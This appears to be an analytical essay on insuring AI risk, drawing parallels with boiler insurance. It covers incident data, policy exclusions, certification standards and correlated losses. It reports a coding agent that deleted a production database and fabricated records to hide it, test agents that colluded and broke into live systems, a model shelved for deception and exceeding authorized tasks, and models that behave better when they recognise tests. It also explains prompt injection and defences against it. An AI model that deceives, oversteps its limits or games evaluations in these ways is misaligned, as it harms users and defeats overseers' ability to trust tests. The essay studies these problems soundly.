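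As with boiler explosions, these counts can't be used to measure danger without knowing how much people used the technology. Trout and colleagues used public data to build indexes of incidents and usage. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew to about four and a half times its level the year before. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and usage about twentyfold, so incidents per use fell by about 80 percent.

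Suppose an insurer charged a company $10,000 in 2023 based on its number of staff, and the company's use of AI then grew at the average rate. By 2025 the expected claims would have quadrupled, but the premium would have stayed the same. If the insurer had charged by usage instead, the premium would have risen twentyfold, to five times what the growth in expected claims justified. Trout and colleagues recommend that premiums take account of usage, but say their data are too noisy for strong conclusions. Trout's employer, which sells AI insurance, produced the analysis.

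Fewer incidents per use may not mean smaller losses, because people now rely on AI for more serious things. Several of the lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 are over deaths, and Trout and colleagues think each of these could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

The public record also leaves out many losses. Many companies settle out of court, and cases that go to trial can take years. Other losses never lead to a lawsuit. Agents are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A coding agent made by Replit deleted a production database after its user had ordered a freeze on changes, then invented about 4,000 records to hide the damage. Agents can also fail unnoticed, because a failing agent may keep producing plausible work where ordinary software would crash.

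Insurers' own records do not yet fill these gaps. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and reported that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Nearly half the underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The underwriters may have picked better customers than average, but that probably does not explain the whole difference.

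Pooled claims can be very useful when somebody studies them. In response to rising premiums in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers and the society of anesthesiologists began to collect claims files and look for common causes. Insurers cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths under anesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though medicine improved in many other ways over those decades, so the decline wasn't all due to the project. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, American antitrust law would let AI insurers pool their claims too, but each has a reason to keep its data from competitors.

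### Break-ins during tests

The closest thing in AI to Hartford's records of boiler defects is a series of break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

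Anthropic described four break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute saw OpenAI and Anthropic models take unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

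None of these incidents seems to have done serious damage, so an insurer could treat them as near-misses, like an overloaded safety valve found before the boiler bursts. Hartford's own staff inspected the boilers and reported defects under the same headings every year. But AI developers largely decide for themselves what to disclose and in what form, although METR's investigation was external. A developer that publishes more near-misses may have more dangerous models or may just be more candid.

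The institute's figure of 10 in 122, or 8 percent, is also not a claim rate, because its tests were designed to bring out dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI had switched off its models' safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If a shop uses an AI model to answer customers' questions, the chance that the model will hack someone else's systems is far below 8 percent.

Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will ever voluntarily report near-misses that could hurt their reputations, and think governments will have to require some disclosure. The European Union already requires reports of serious AI incidents, but much of the information will go only to regulators. In American aviation, people can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and CSIS proposes something similar for AI.

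### Nine tests of an insurable risk

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance company chief executives.

| Criterion | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI |
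| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance, in a pattern they can estimate | Models and their uses keep changing, and tools for checking output are poor |
| Maximum possible loss | They can survive the worst case | Bad code or advice could disrupt a whole sector |
| Average loss | The usual claim is moderate | Fines and copyright claims can be very large |
| Loss frequency | Similar losses happen often enough to count | Data are scarce and uses vary widely |
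| Information | They know roughly what the customer knows | They struggle to verify a customer's systems and safeguards |
| Premium | It covers costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty adds a surcharge that small firms may not be able to pay |
| Coverage limit | It is high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Society accepts the cover | It might pay for harmful or biased content |
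| Legality | The law allows the cover and makes its scope clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are unsettled |

Jia and colleagues find outright failures only among the first five criteria, which concern the losses themselves. In a summary, the Geneva Association (2026) singles out three of them: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and the gap in information.

Jia and colleagues admit that judging whether generative AI meets the criteria for insurability is subjective, and some of its failures to meet them look more serious than others. The average loss is hard to estimate partly because "generative AI" covers so many activities. They find that older, narrower AI, built for one task such as sorting applications, meets the criteria fairly well. An insurer might therefore make progress by covering one use at a time. Jia and colleagues also expect losses to become frequent enough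 to count in the medium term.

The information gap may last longer. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the report, points out that outsiders can often judge a company's cybersecurity from public data but can't see most of its AI systems. Cyber insurers' experience may not carry over to AI in other ways either. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that standard cyber controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Her company hopes to sell insurers evidence about AI risk, so she has an interest in that conclusion.

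Jia and colleagues also surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions at companies in six countries. More than 90 percent wanted cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it, though their answers didn't commit them to paying. Demand was strongest among firms that used AI most and firms that had already suffered a severe failure, which Jia and colleagues treat as a sign of adverse selection. That is a reasonable concern, but an insurer can ask about usage and past failures and set premiums accordingly. Differences it can't see, such as whether anyone checks the AI system's work, are a bigger problem.

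In another result, frequent small failures did not make firms more likely to want insurance. Firms therefore seem to want protection mainly against large losses, which are the ones insurers are least willing to cover.

Boiler insurance would also have failed some of Berliner's criteria. Hartford set its first rates with little experience, and fifty years later Fitch still could not price the worst explosions. So failing several criteria does not rule out a useful market. But inspectors could find defects in boilers, and Hartford's losses were mostly independent, advantages that AI insurers largely lack.

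### A thousand companies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies, and each company has a 1 percent chance of losing the full amount in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 losses a year, and between 4 and 16 in 95 percent of years.

Now suppose all the companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is a fault in the model that would hit them all. Each company still has a 1 percent chance of a loss, and the insurer's average yearly loss is still $10 million. But the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

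| | Independent losses | One shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Most common result | About 10 claims | No claims |
| Loss in a one-in-a-hundred bad year | $18 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the average loss | $8 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital per policy, at 10 percent | $800 | $99,000 |

Correlation makes insurance expensive because an insurer must keep enough money to survive a bad year, and its investors want a return on that money. The last row shows the effect on premiums. Before other expenses, the insurer with independent customers could charge $10,800 for $1 million of cover. The insurer whose customers share a model would have to charge $109,000, and hardly anyone would buy cover at that price.

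Most real groups of customers will fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each company has a 0.9 percent chance each year of a mishap of its own, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of a fault that hits everyone. The average loss is still about $10 million a year, but in nearly every year the insurer will see only around nine unrelated claims. After twenty years, there is a 98 percent chance that the shared fault has never appeared. The insurer's claims records would then show almost the right average but contain no sign that a single fault could cause a $1 billion loss.

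Trout and colleagues report that three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business deployments. In 2025 OpenAI made one of its models more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later, after many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Every business that relied on that version would have received the change at about the same time.

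The danger can also come from sources other than model providers. Lyons (2026) points out in *Arising Out of AI?* that one miscalibrated AI camera on a production line could pass thousands of defective products, each of which might lead to a claim. A single court ruling could also expand developers' or users' liability, which would raise the expected losses of many policyholders at once. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

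Losses may be less correlated than in the example for several reasons. Each large developer offers several models that fail in different ways. Many companies that build on these models keep a competitor's model ready as a backup, and developers often fix faults quickly. So far, attacks that could affect AI systems everywhere exist only as research demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. But a backup helps most in an outage, which everyone notices, and much less if the main model keeps running but gives slightly wrong medical or financial advice for months.

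The closest thing to a full-scale trial came in July 2024, when a faulty update to ordinary software from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout and colleagues put the American losses in the tens of billions of dollars, while insurers worldwide collect only about $16 billion a year in cyber premiums. Insurers survived partly because they had covered only a small part of the damage.

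A low limit for each customer doesn't solve this problem, as fire insurers found when whole cities burned. If 1,000 customers each have $25 million of cover and one fault hits them all, the insurer owes $25 billion. Fire insurers could at least use maps to add up how much they insured on each block, but according to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same models, cloud companies and data sources.

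Insurers can exclude losses that begin with a fault at the model's developer, and Trout and colleagues advise them to do so for now. Enforcing this exclusion requires records good enough to trace an error back to the model. The exclusion also leaves customers with losses they could neither foresee nor prevent.

### Exclusions at the end of 2026

Most business insurance policies were written before generative AI became common and don't mention it. If an AI system causes damage that the policy would otherwise cover, the insurer will probably have to pay. Lawyers call this unstated coverage "silent AI". Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 it made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, and insurers had charged nothing for it.

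In January 2026 ISO, which grades towns and also drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies, which Jergler (2026) describes in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if the harm arises out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work.

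The phrase "arising out of" could exclude many claims. If a chatbot drafted the manual for a heater and a customer got burned after following it, the insurer might refuse to pay for what looks like an ordinary product accident. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed even broader wording that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. It could let an insurer try to deny a claim just because the person suing said AI was involved.

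CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. But insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG got permission for one and said it had no plans to use it. In July, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

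In August, 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). No admitted insurer (one licensed by the state) was selling a product to replace the lost cover. By September the ISO exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*), probably still a small share of the millions that American businesses hold. Most insurers' policies still did not mention AI that month (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

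The exclusions kept spreading during the autumn, and *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports them in professional liability policies as well. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle could be expected to object, since brokers earn their living by finding cover for clients, but a business is still worse off if it can't tell whether its policy will pay.

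CSIS overstates the gap in one respect. It counts 90 of 112 combinations as excluded in a table by the broker Aon, which sets 14 kinds of AI loss against 8 kinds of policy. That count includes combinations nobody would expect to be covered, with or without AI, such as an employment policy paying for patent infringement. A business only needs one of its policies to cover each loss.

An exclusion might make a company more careful, but only if the company knows about it. Kenneally says many companies have lost cover for AI without realizing it. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60 percent of medium-sized and large firms believed they were already insured for generative AI. Exclusions also give the insurer no reason to inspect anything. CSIS calls this regulating by withdrawal, but a company that continues without cover or inspection is hardly regulated.

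### Specialist policies and the large developers

A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer tests the customer's AI model, agrees on an acceptable error rate, and pays if the model does worse. Suppose a lender buys a tool that should misread no more than 2 percent of mortgage applications, and it misreads 5 percent of 100,000. If each of the 3,000 extra errors costs $200 to correct, the policy would pay $600,000 without a lawsuit. This is closer to Hartford's method than anything else on the market, because the insurer examines the machine before insuring it.

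Armilla, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's, covers legal costs and damages when an AI model makes errors or performs worse than expected. It began in 2023 by selling performance guarantees backed by reinsurers, according to Carrier Management (2025). Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers up to $50 million. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven kinds of policy in June 2026. China's largest property insurer is testing a policy for copyright and reputational claims over AI-generated content.

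The policies tend to suit companies that control their own models. In 2024, for example, AXA XL extended its cyber insurance to cover contaminated training data and violations of the EU's AI law, but mainly for businesses that develop or deploy their own generative models. Companies that just pay for access to ChatGPT, which are far more common, may not qualify because they can't show the insurer how the model was trained or tested.

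The largest developers cannot buy nearly enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and CSIS says Anthropic is paying it from its own funds. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for AI model providers. A large company can buy billions of dollars of cover in an established line such as property.

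Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive can set money aside for future claims and may buy reinsurance. But without reinsurance, the developer still pays for its own losses, and no outsider has money at stake in judging whether its models are safe.

Developers also pass risk to their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. If a company pays $100,000 a year for a model and a fault in it causes $5 million of damage, the company can recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI. Copyright claims are an exception, because the main developers promise to protect business customers against them. Most other losses fall mainly on customers, even though only the developer can fix the model.

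### What insurers could learn to price

For everyday errors, an insurer may not need decades of claims. Trout and colleagues suggest using test results and records of usage to estimate expected losses. In a simple version, which leaves out inspection and other costs:

expected loss = number of uses × rate of serious errors × share of errors that lead to a claim × average claim

Suppose a company's chatbot has a million conversations a year and gives seriously wrong advice in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 in total. If 1 in 20 of those errors leads to a claim and the average claim is $20,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. Halving the error rate would save the insurer $50,000 a year. A competent insurer could offer part of that as a discount, since fire insurers charged extra for open lift shafts on weaker evidence.

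Tests can supply only the error rate. The insurer still needs real claims to learn how many errors lead to lawsuits and how much those lawsuits cost, and those figures may soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues say the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. If expected losses doubled every year and an insurer based its prices on two-year-old claims, it would charge a quarter of what it needed.

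Criminals' use of AI makes cyber losses especially hard to predict. According to an analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Ransomware once required a team of people, whose pay limited how many victims were worth attacking. If AI agents can do the work, criminals can profit from attacking small businesses they used to ignore, and insurers can learn little about those businesses' future claims from their past ones.

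These problems are difficult, but insurers that misjudge losses of this size can correct their mistakes at the next renewal. Trout and colleagues think companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. However, that forecast comes partly from people who would sell the policies, and cyber insurers took about twenty years to build a large market.

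### Losses too large to insure

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes of up to about $50 billion and almost none beyond that. Their examples of catastrophes above that amount include an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon and the loss of human control over an AI system. For comparison, they put American losses from the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion and from the COVID-19 pandemic at about $20 trillion in today's money. Only governments could pay on that scale, which is why most proposals for catastrophe cover include a public backstop. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

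An insurer also has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. Suppose an AI developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and holds $300 million of cover. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $300,000. A precaution that costs $10 million a year and halves that chance would reduce the expected harm by $50 million a year but save the insurer only $150,000, so the insurer would have little financial reason to demand it.

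An insurer that doesn't cover a catastrophe might still demand precautions against it, because the same precautions can prevent smaller losses that it does cover. Hartford's inspections protected firemen even when its policies did not cover their deaths. An AI agent that ignores its restrictions might cause many $1 million break-ins before it caused a catastrophe, and an insurer that paid for the break-ins would want developers to fix the weakness behind both. Trout and colleagues hope that insurance can reduce even uninsurable risks in this way. But it would do little about a danger that doesn't also cause smaller losses, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon but otherwise works well.

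## Whether an inspector can tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one

When a Hartford inspector's hammer went through a boiler plate, he knew at once that the boiler was dangerous and what its owner had to replace. AI auditors can find some defects almost as easily. For example, AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read. A web page might include text, too faint for a person to notice, instructing a shopping agent to send its user's card details to a stranger. To prevent such thefts, Trout and colleagues recommend a "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send messages or make important changes. An auditor can check an agent's settings against this rule without understanding the model inside it.

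The model is much harder to inspect. Training sets its billions of internal numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do. Auditors therefore have to give it tasks and watch how it behaves. The main kinds of test are these:

- Performance evaluation: testers give the system ordinary tasks and count its errors.
- Red teaming: testers attack the system, for example with hidden instructions, to see how much harm they can make it do.
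- Chaos testing: testers break one part of a system, such as one agent in a team, and see whether the rest contain the damage.

These tests can distinguish between systems. Researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several developers' models and got very different results, although the models were about equally capable. Trout and colleagues attribute the difference to the developers' safeguards, which an insurer covering copyright claims would want to know about. But the results depend on how hard the testers try. A model that refuses a harmful request at first will often comply by the tenth attempt, so a test that tries each request only once would miss the fault.

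### The AIUC-1 standard

In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It has more than fifty requirements, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Trout and colleagues compare it with three other standards, and the differences are clearest for hallucinations, false statements that AI systems present as fact.

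| Standard | Publisher | Revised | Requirement on hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization (not the Insurance Services Office) | Probably every five years | None by name; the organization must define and document its own checks |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government agency | Every few years | None; it recommends ways to measure and reduce them |
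| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | A general check for invalid output |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Every three months | Specific safeguards and a pass in outside tests |

AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that sets a score the system must reach. Trout and colleagues, three of whom disclose that they work for AIUC, liken this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. They also acknowledge that the standard is rigid and burdensome, and that companies have to keep up with its changes.

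Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorized to carry out the audits, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The company seeking a certificate chooses which agent to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps in its safeguards, help to close them, and then test the agent. The auditor then reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. Sensiba, another audit firm, says auditors must examine the code, settings and logs of the working product. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certificate lasts twelve months, with new technical tests at least every three months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says the quarterly tests check for problems including deception, bias, dangerous advice and answers outside the agent's job.

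ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to get an insurance policy based on the certificate. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and the policy covers mistakes such as giving a customer wrong information. The accounting firm KPMG had one of its agents certified in August after more than 900 tests, and it lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other certified companies (KPMG, 2026). In October the American accountants' institute, the AICPA, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

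Even thousands of tests can leave uncertainty about how often an AI agent fails. ElevenLabs' 5,835 tests come to about 417 per category. If an agent passed all 417 tests in one category, and the tests were a fair sample of its ordinary work, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.7 percent. An agent with that failure rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing 417 tests in a row, and would fail about 7,000 times in a million conversations. The tests are deliberately harder than ordinary work, so the real rate is probably lower, but nobody can say how much lower without records from use. ElevenLabs did not publish how many tests its agents failed.

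The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company seeking certification decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. A certificate for one agent may therefore not apply to the one a customer uses. Under some of the safety and society headings, the auditor can accept documents alone. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. But Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, says in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC earns commission on a partner insurer's policies and does not carry the full risk itself. AIUC would still suffer if its partner lost money and left, but less directly than Hartford did when a boiler burst.

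### Insuring an error rate

Munich Re and Armilla insure AI performance more directly, by paying when a model does worse than expected. Munich Re first reviews how the customer developed the model, then bases the premium on the model's quality and how stable its performance is. It gives the example of a regional bank that wants to use AI models instead of human valuers to price houses before lending on them. The bank's existing insurance covered overestimates by valuers, and the bank worries that a model could make the same mistake.

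An insurer can measure this kind of error quite accurately. Suppose the model overvalues 2 percent of houses. If the insurer tests it on 10,000 past sales, the measured rate will fall between 1.7 and 2.3 percent about nineteen times out of twenty. The bank's records show what each house sold for, so the insurer does not need a history of claims.

The harder problem is that the error rate may change after the policy starts. The Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguishes two causes. The inputs may change, as when a bank whose valuation model was trained on city flats starts lending on farmhouses. Or the right answer may change for the same input, as when prices fall and a house that was worth $400,000 is now worth $300,000. A good score beforehand doesn't rule out either, so the insurer has to keep measuring.

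Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* describes a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 percent to 85 percent, which triples its errors. The policy could pay out for this drop, although a single mistake would not be enough. But a chatbot that was 85 percent accurate from the start would give its users just as many wrong answers without triggering a claim. This type of policy therefore rewards steady performance, and it rewards good performance only if the insurer charges more for a poor starting score or turns the customer away. Munich Re charges more for a poor score, and Tom Graham of Chaucer, the insurer behind Armilla's policies, said Chaucer would turn away systems it judged too prone to failure.

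Mosaic, a Bermuda insurer, works with Munich Re to offer up to €15 million in cover against an AI system missing an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette. But Munich Re describes its cover as suited to frequent, small losses. Insuring accuracy this way works because each prediction soon proves right or wrong, and thousands accumulate within months.

### Whether certified systems lose less

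Neither ElevenLabs nor KPMG gave any figures for losses before or after certification, and the AIUC-1 standard is too new to have much of a record. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to spend the first stage of the market learning which safeguards reduce losses and which tests predict them. So AIUC-1's supporters do not yet know which of its fifty or so requirements matter.

An insurer will need a lot of data to find out whether certified agents are safer. Suppose 2 percent of uncertified agents lead to a claim each year, and certification cuts this to 1 percent. The insurer would have to follow about 2,300 certified agents and 2,300 similar uncertified ones for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate, just as careful owners were more likely to install sprinklers early.

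The closest evidence comes from cyber insurance. In a survey of German businesses that Trout and colleagues cite, cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years among insured companies and by about 250 percent in the economy as a whole. The survey is better evidence than most in this field because it includes companies without insurance. But cyber insurers often turn away companies with weak security, so the insured companies' losses might have grown more slowly even without insurance.

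Trout and colleagues also observe that the gap between the cyber insurers with the lowest loss ratios and those with the highest widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. They attribute the lower ratios to better screening and advice. That may be partly right, but luck would produce a gap even if all the insurers were equally skilled, and it makes a bigger difference in a year of large claims. A stronger test would identify the insurers with the strictest requirements in advance and check whether their customers then had fewer losses.

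### What developers' tests can detect

AIUC-1 has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying models. A certified customer service agent may therefore run on a model that the auditor has tested only in that job. Buyers and insurers depend mostly on the frontier developer's tests of the model itself.

Those tests can find serious problems. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that people had authorized. The tests evidently distinguished this model from ones OpenAI had been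 willing to sell, and they led the company to give up a planned release, so an insurer would value a similar inspection.

An insurer would still not know how dangerous the model was. A developer can count how often a model deceives its testers, but an insurer needs to know how often it would deceive customers and what that would cost. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November 2026 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*). If a new model scores better than a rejected one, the developer may have removed the fault, or the model may only have become less likely to show it during a test.

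Inspectors may struggle to tell whether an AI system is safe, partly because models can often tell when they are being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3, now an old model, to reason about a written set of rules before acting. Across 26 tests for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. It misbehaved less when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware. They could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the model recognizing tests.

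An AI model that can recognize tests could seem much safer to an inspector than it is. Suppose a model never misbehaves in tasks it recognizes as tests but misbehaves in 4 percent of all other tasks. If it recognizes nine out of ten tests, its testers will record a rate of 0.4 percent, a tenth of the true rate. An inspector's presence did not change how a boiler worked, though it might have changed how the attendant ran it.

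An inspector could also overestimate how dangerous a system is. The Anthropic models that broke into real systems during tests might have been more careful if the company had not told them they were in a simulation. A system's behaviour in a test may therefore make it look more or less dangerous than it would be in use.

Testing can miss rare failures even if the model cannot recognize a test. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, a developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Customers who then give the model ten million tasks a day will see the failure about a hundred times a day. Red teaming can find some rare failures sooner by looking for the conditions that cause them, but it does not show how often those conditions will occur.

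### A year is a long time in AI

Boiler inspectors could rely on yearly visits because most corrosion took at least that long to become dangerous. AI models change much faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. At this pace, time horizons grow about tenfold during a one-year policy, so if an insurer examines a coding agent whose model can handle three-hour tasks, the newest model at renewal will handle tasks of about thirty hours. Even in the three months between AIUC-1's technical tests, the time horizon grows by almost 80 percent.

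An insured agent stays the same if its owner keeps the same model and gives it the same work. Upgrading the model can change both the chance of a loss and its size, and the insurer can't tell in which direction without testing again. A newer model may make fewer mistakes at the old tasks, but people tend to give a more capable agent longer jobs and more freedom. Schellman notes that an agent may go through hundreds of rounds of decisions before a person sees the result.

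AI capabilities are also getting harder to measure, METR has found. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, and evaluators can't rank models with a test that they all pass. Unlike boiler inspectors, who could use the same hammer on each year's new boilers, AI evaluators have to keep inventing harder tasks and finding experts who can judge the answers.

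Insurers could respond by writing shorter policies or by requiring notice before a customer changes models. Trout and colleagues prefer continuous monitoring, using data from the companies that supply the models. The insurer could see which version a customer was using, whether the customer had switched off the supplier's content filter, how often the agent moved money or changed files, and whether a person was approving those actions as planned. Like a pressure gauge that the insurer could read remotely, this monitoring would catch some faults that come and go between inspections. But CSIS notes that insurers currently cannot see even which models their customers use.

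### What a sprinkler for AI would need

The factory mutuals got mills to install sprinklers because an inspector could see whether a mill had them, the mutuals knew from their records that sprinklers reduced losses, and a member who refused stood to lose more than the sprinklers cost. An alignment method would have to meet the same three conditions before insurers could spread its use. The table also includes safeguards outside the model, such as limits on what an agent may do, because these are further along.

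| Requirement | Sprinkler | Safeguard around an agent | Alignment training inside a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A test that it is installed | The inspector looks up | Auditors can read code and settings | Mostly the developer's private records |
| A measured effect on losses | Fire records | Test results only | Test results only, and the model may recognize the tests |
| A discount larger than the cost | Yes | Plausible | Unlikely with the cover now available |

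A safeguard around the model is fairly easy to verify. CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, separates the instructions an agent follows from the material it reads, so the agent cannot take instructions from text on a web page. An auditor can confirm this separation from the software's design. Other defences try to recognize malicious text, and a clever attacker may get past them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less to cover systems that use designs like CaMeL, much as fire insurers charged less for a brick building than for a wooden one.

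Alignment training changes the model's internal numbers, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether the developer used a particular method or used it properly. Unless the developer shares its training records, an auditor can only test behaviour. The study of o3 used such tests and measured a large fall in covert actions, the kind of result Woodbury got when he timed sprinkler heads under a box of steam. But AI has no equivalent of the mutuals' fire records, which showed what happened in real mills.

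The discount is the most practical obstacle. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass the audit could get better terms, as cars with airbags do. According to Trout and colleagues, cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security, and a nuclear plant's premium can vary by up to about 40 percent depending on its engineering reports. Suppose AI cover costs 1 percent of the policy limit each year. A company that buys $50 million of cover for its agents would pay $500,000 a year, and a 25 percent discount would save it $125,000, enough to pay for a safeguard costing $60,000 a year.

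A frontier developer with $300 million of cover would pay $3 million a year at the same rate, so even a 40 percent discount would save it only $1.2 million a year. If an alignment method cost $20 million a year in computing and staff time, the developer would have little reason to adopt it just to lower its premium. It would need $5 billion of cover for the discount to match that cost.

Developers may adopt the method anyway if it makes their models more useful. In their opinion piece on AI security, Trout and colleagues say that alignment techniques helped make ChatGPT popular by making models easier to direct. Insurers would also have few companies to persuade, since three developers supply most business users. But on these figures, insurance would do little to encourage a method that makes models safer without making them more useful, or one that delays a release.

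### Tests in place of a loss history

Trout considers complaints about the lack of loss data a distraction, because every new risk starts without any. He argues that AI is easier to learn about than nuclear power was. Nobody could push a working reactor toward an accident to see what happened, but anyone with access to an AI system can attack it thousands of times at little cost. Insurers also already know much of what they need to know about the size of losses, such as the cost of a copyright suit or a data breach.

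Trout and colleagues add that tests have two advantages over claims records. Tests assess the particular system, whereas an average of past claims would treat two companies alike if they used the same model with very different safeguards. Tests also assess the system as it is now, whereas claims records may cover models that nobody uses any more.

An insurer could also combine test results for separate safeguards, much as nuclear engineers combined the failure rates of pumps. Suppose tests show that an agent attempts a forbidden payment in one task out of 10,000, that its permission settings block 99 of every 100 such attempts, and that a human reviewer stops nine of every ten that get through. A forbidden payment will then succeed once in ten million tasks if these failures are independent, but once in a million if every false invoice that gets past the settings also fools the reviewer.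 The insurer could estimate all these rates within weeks.

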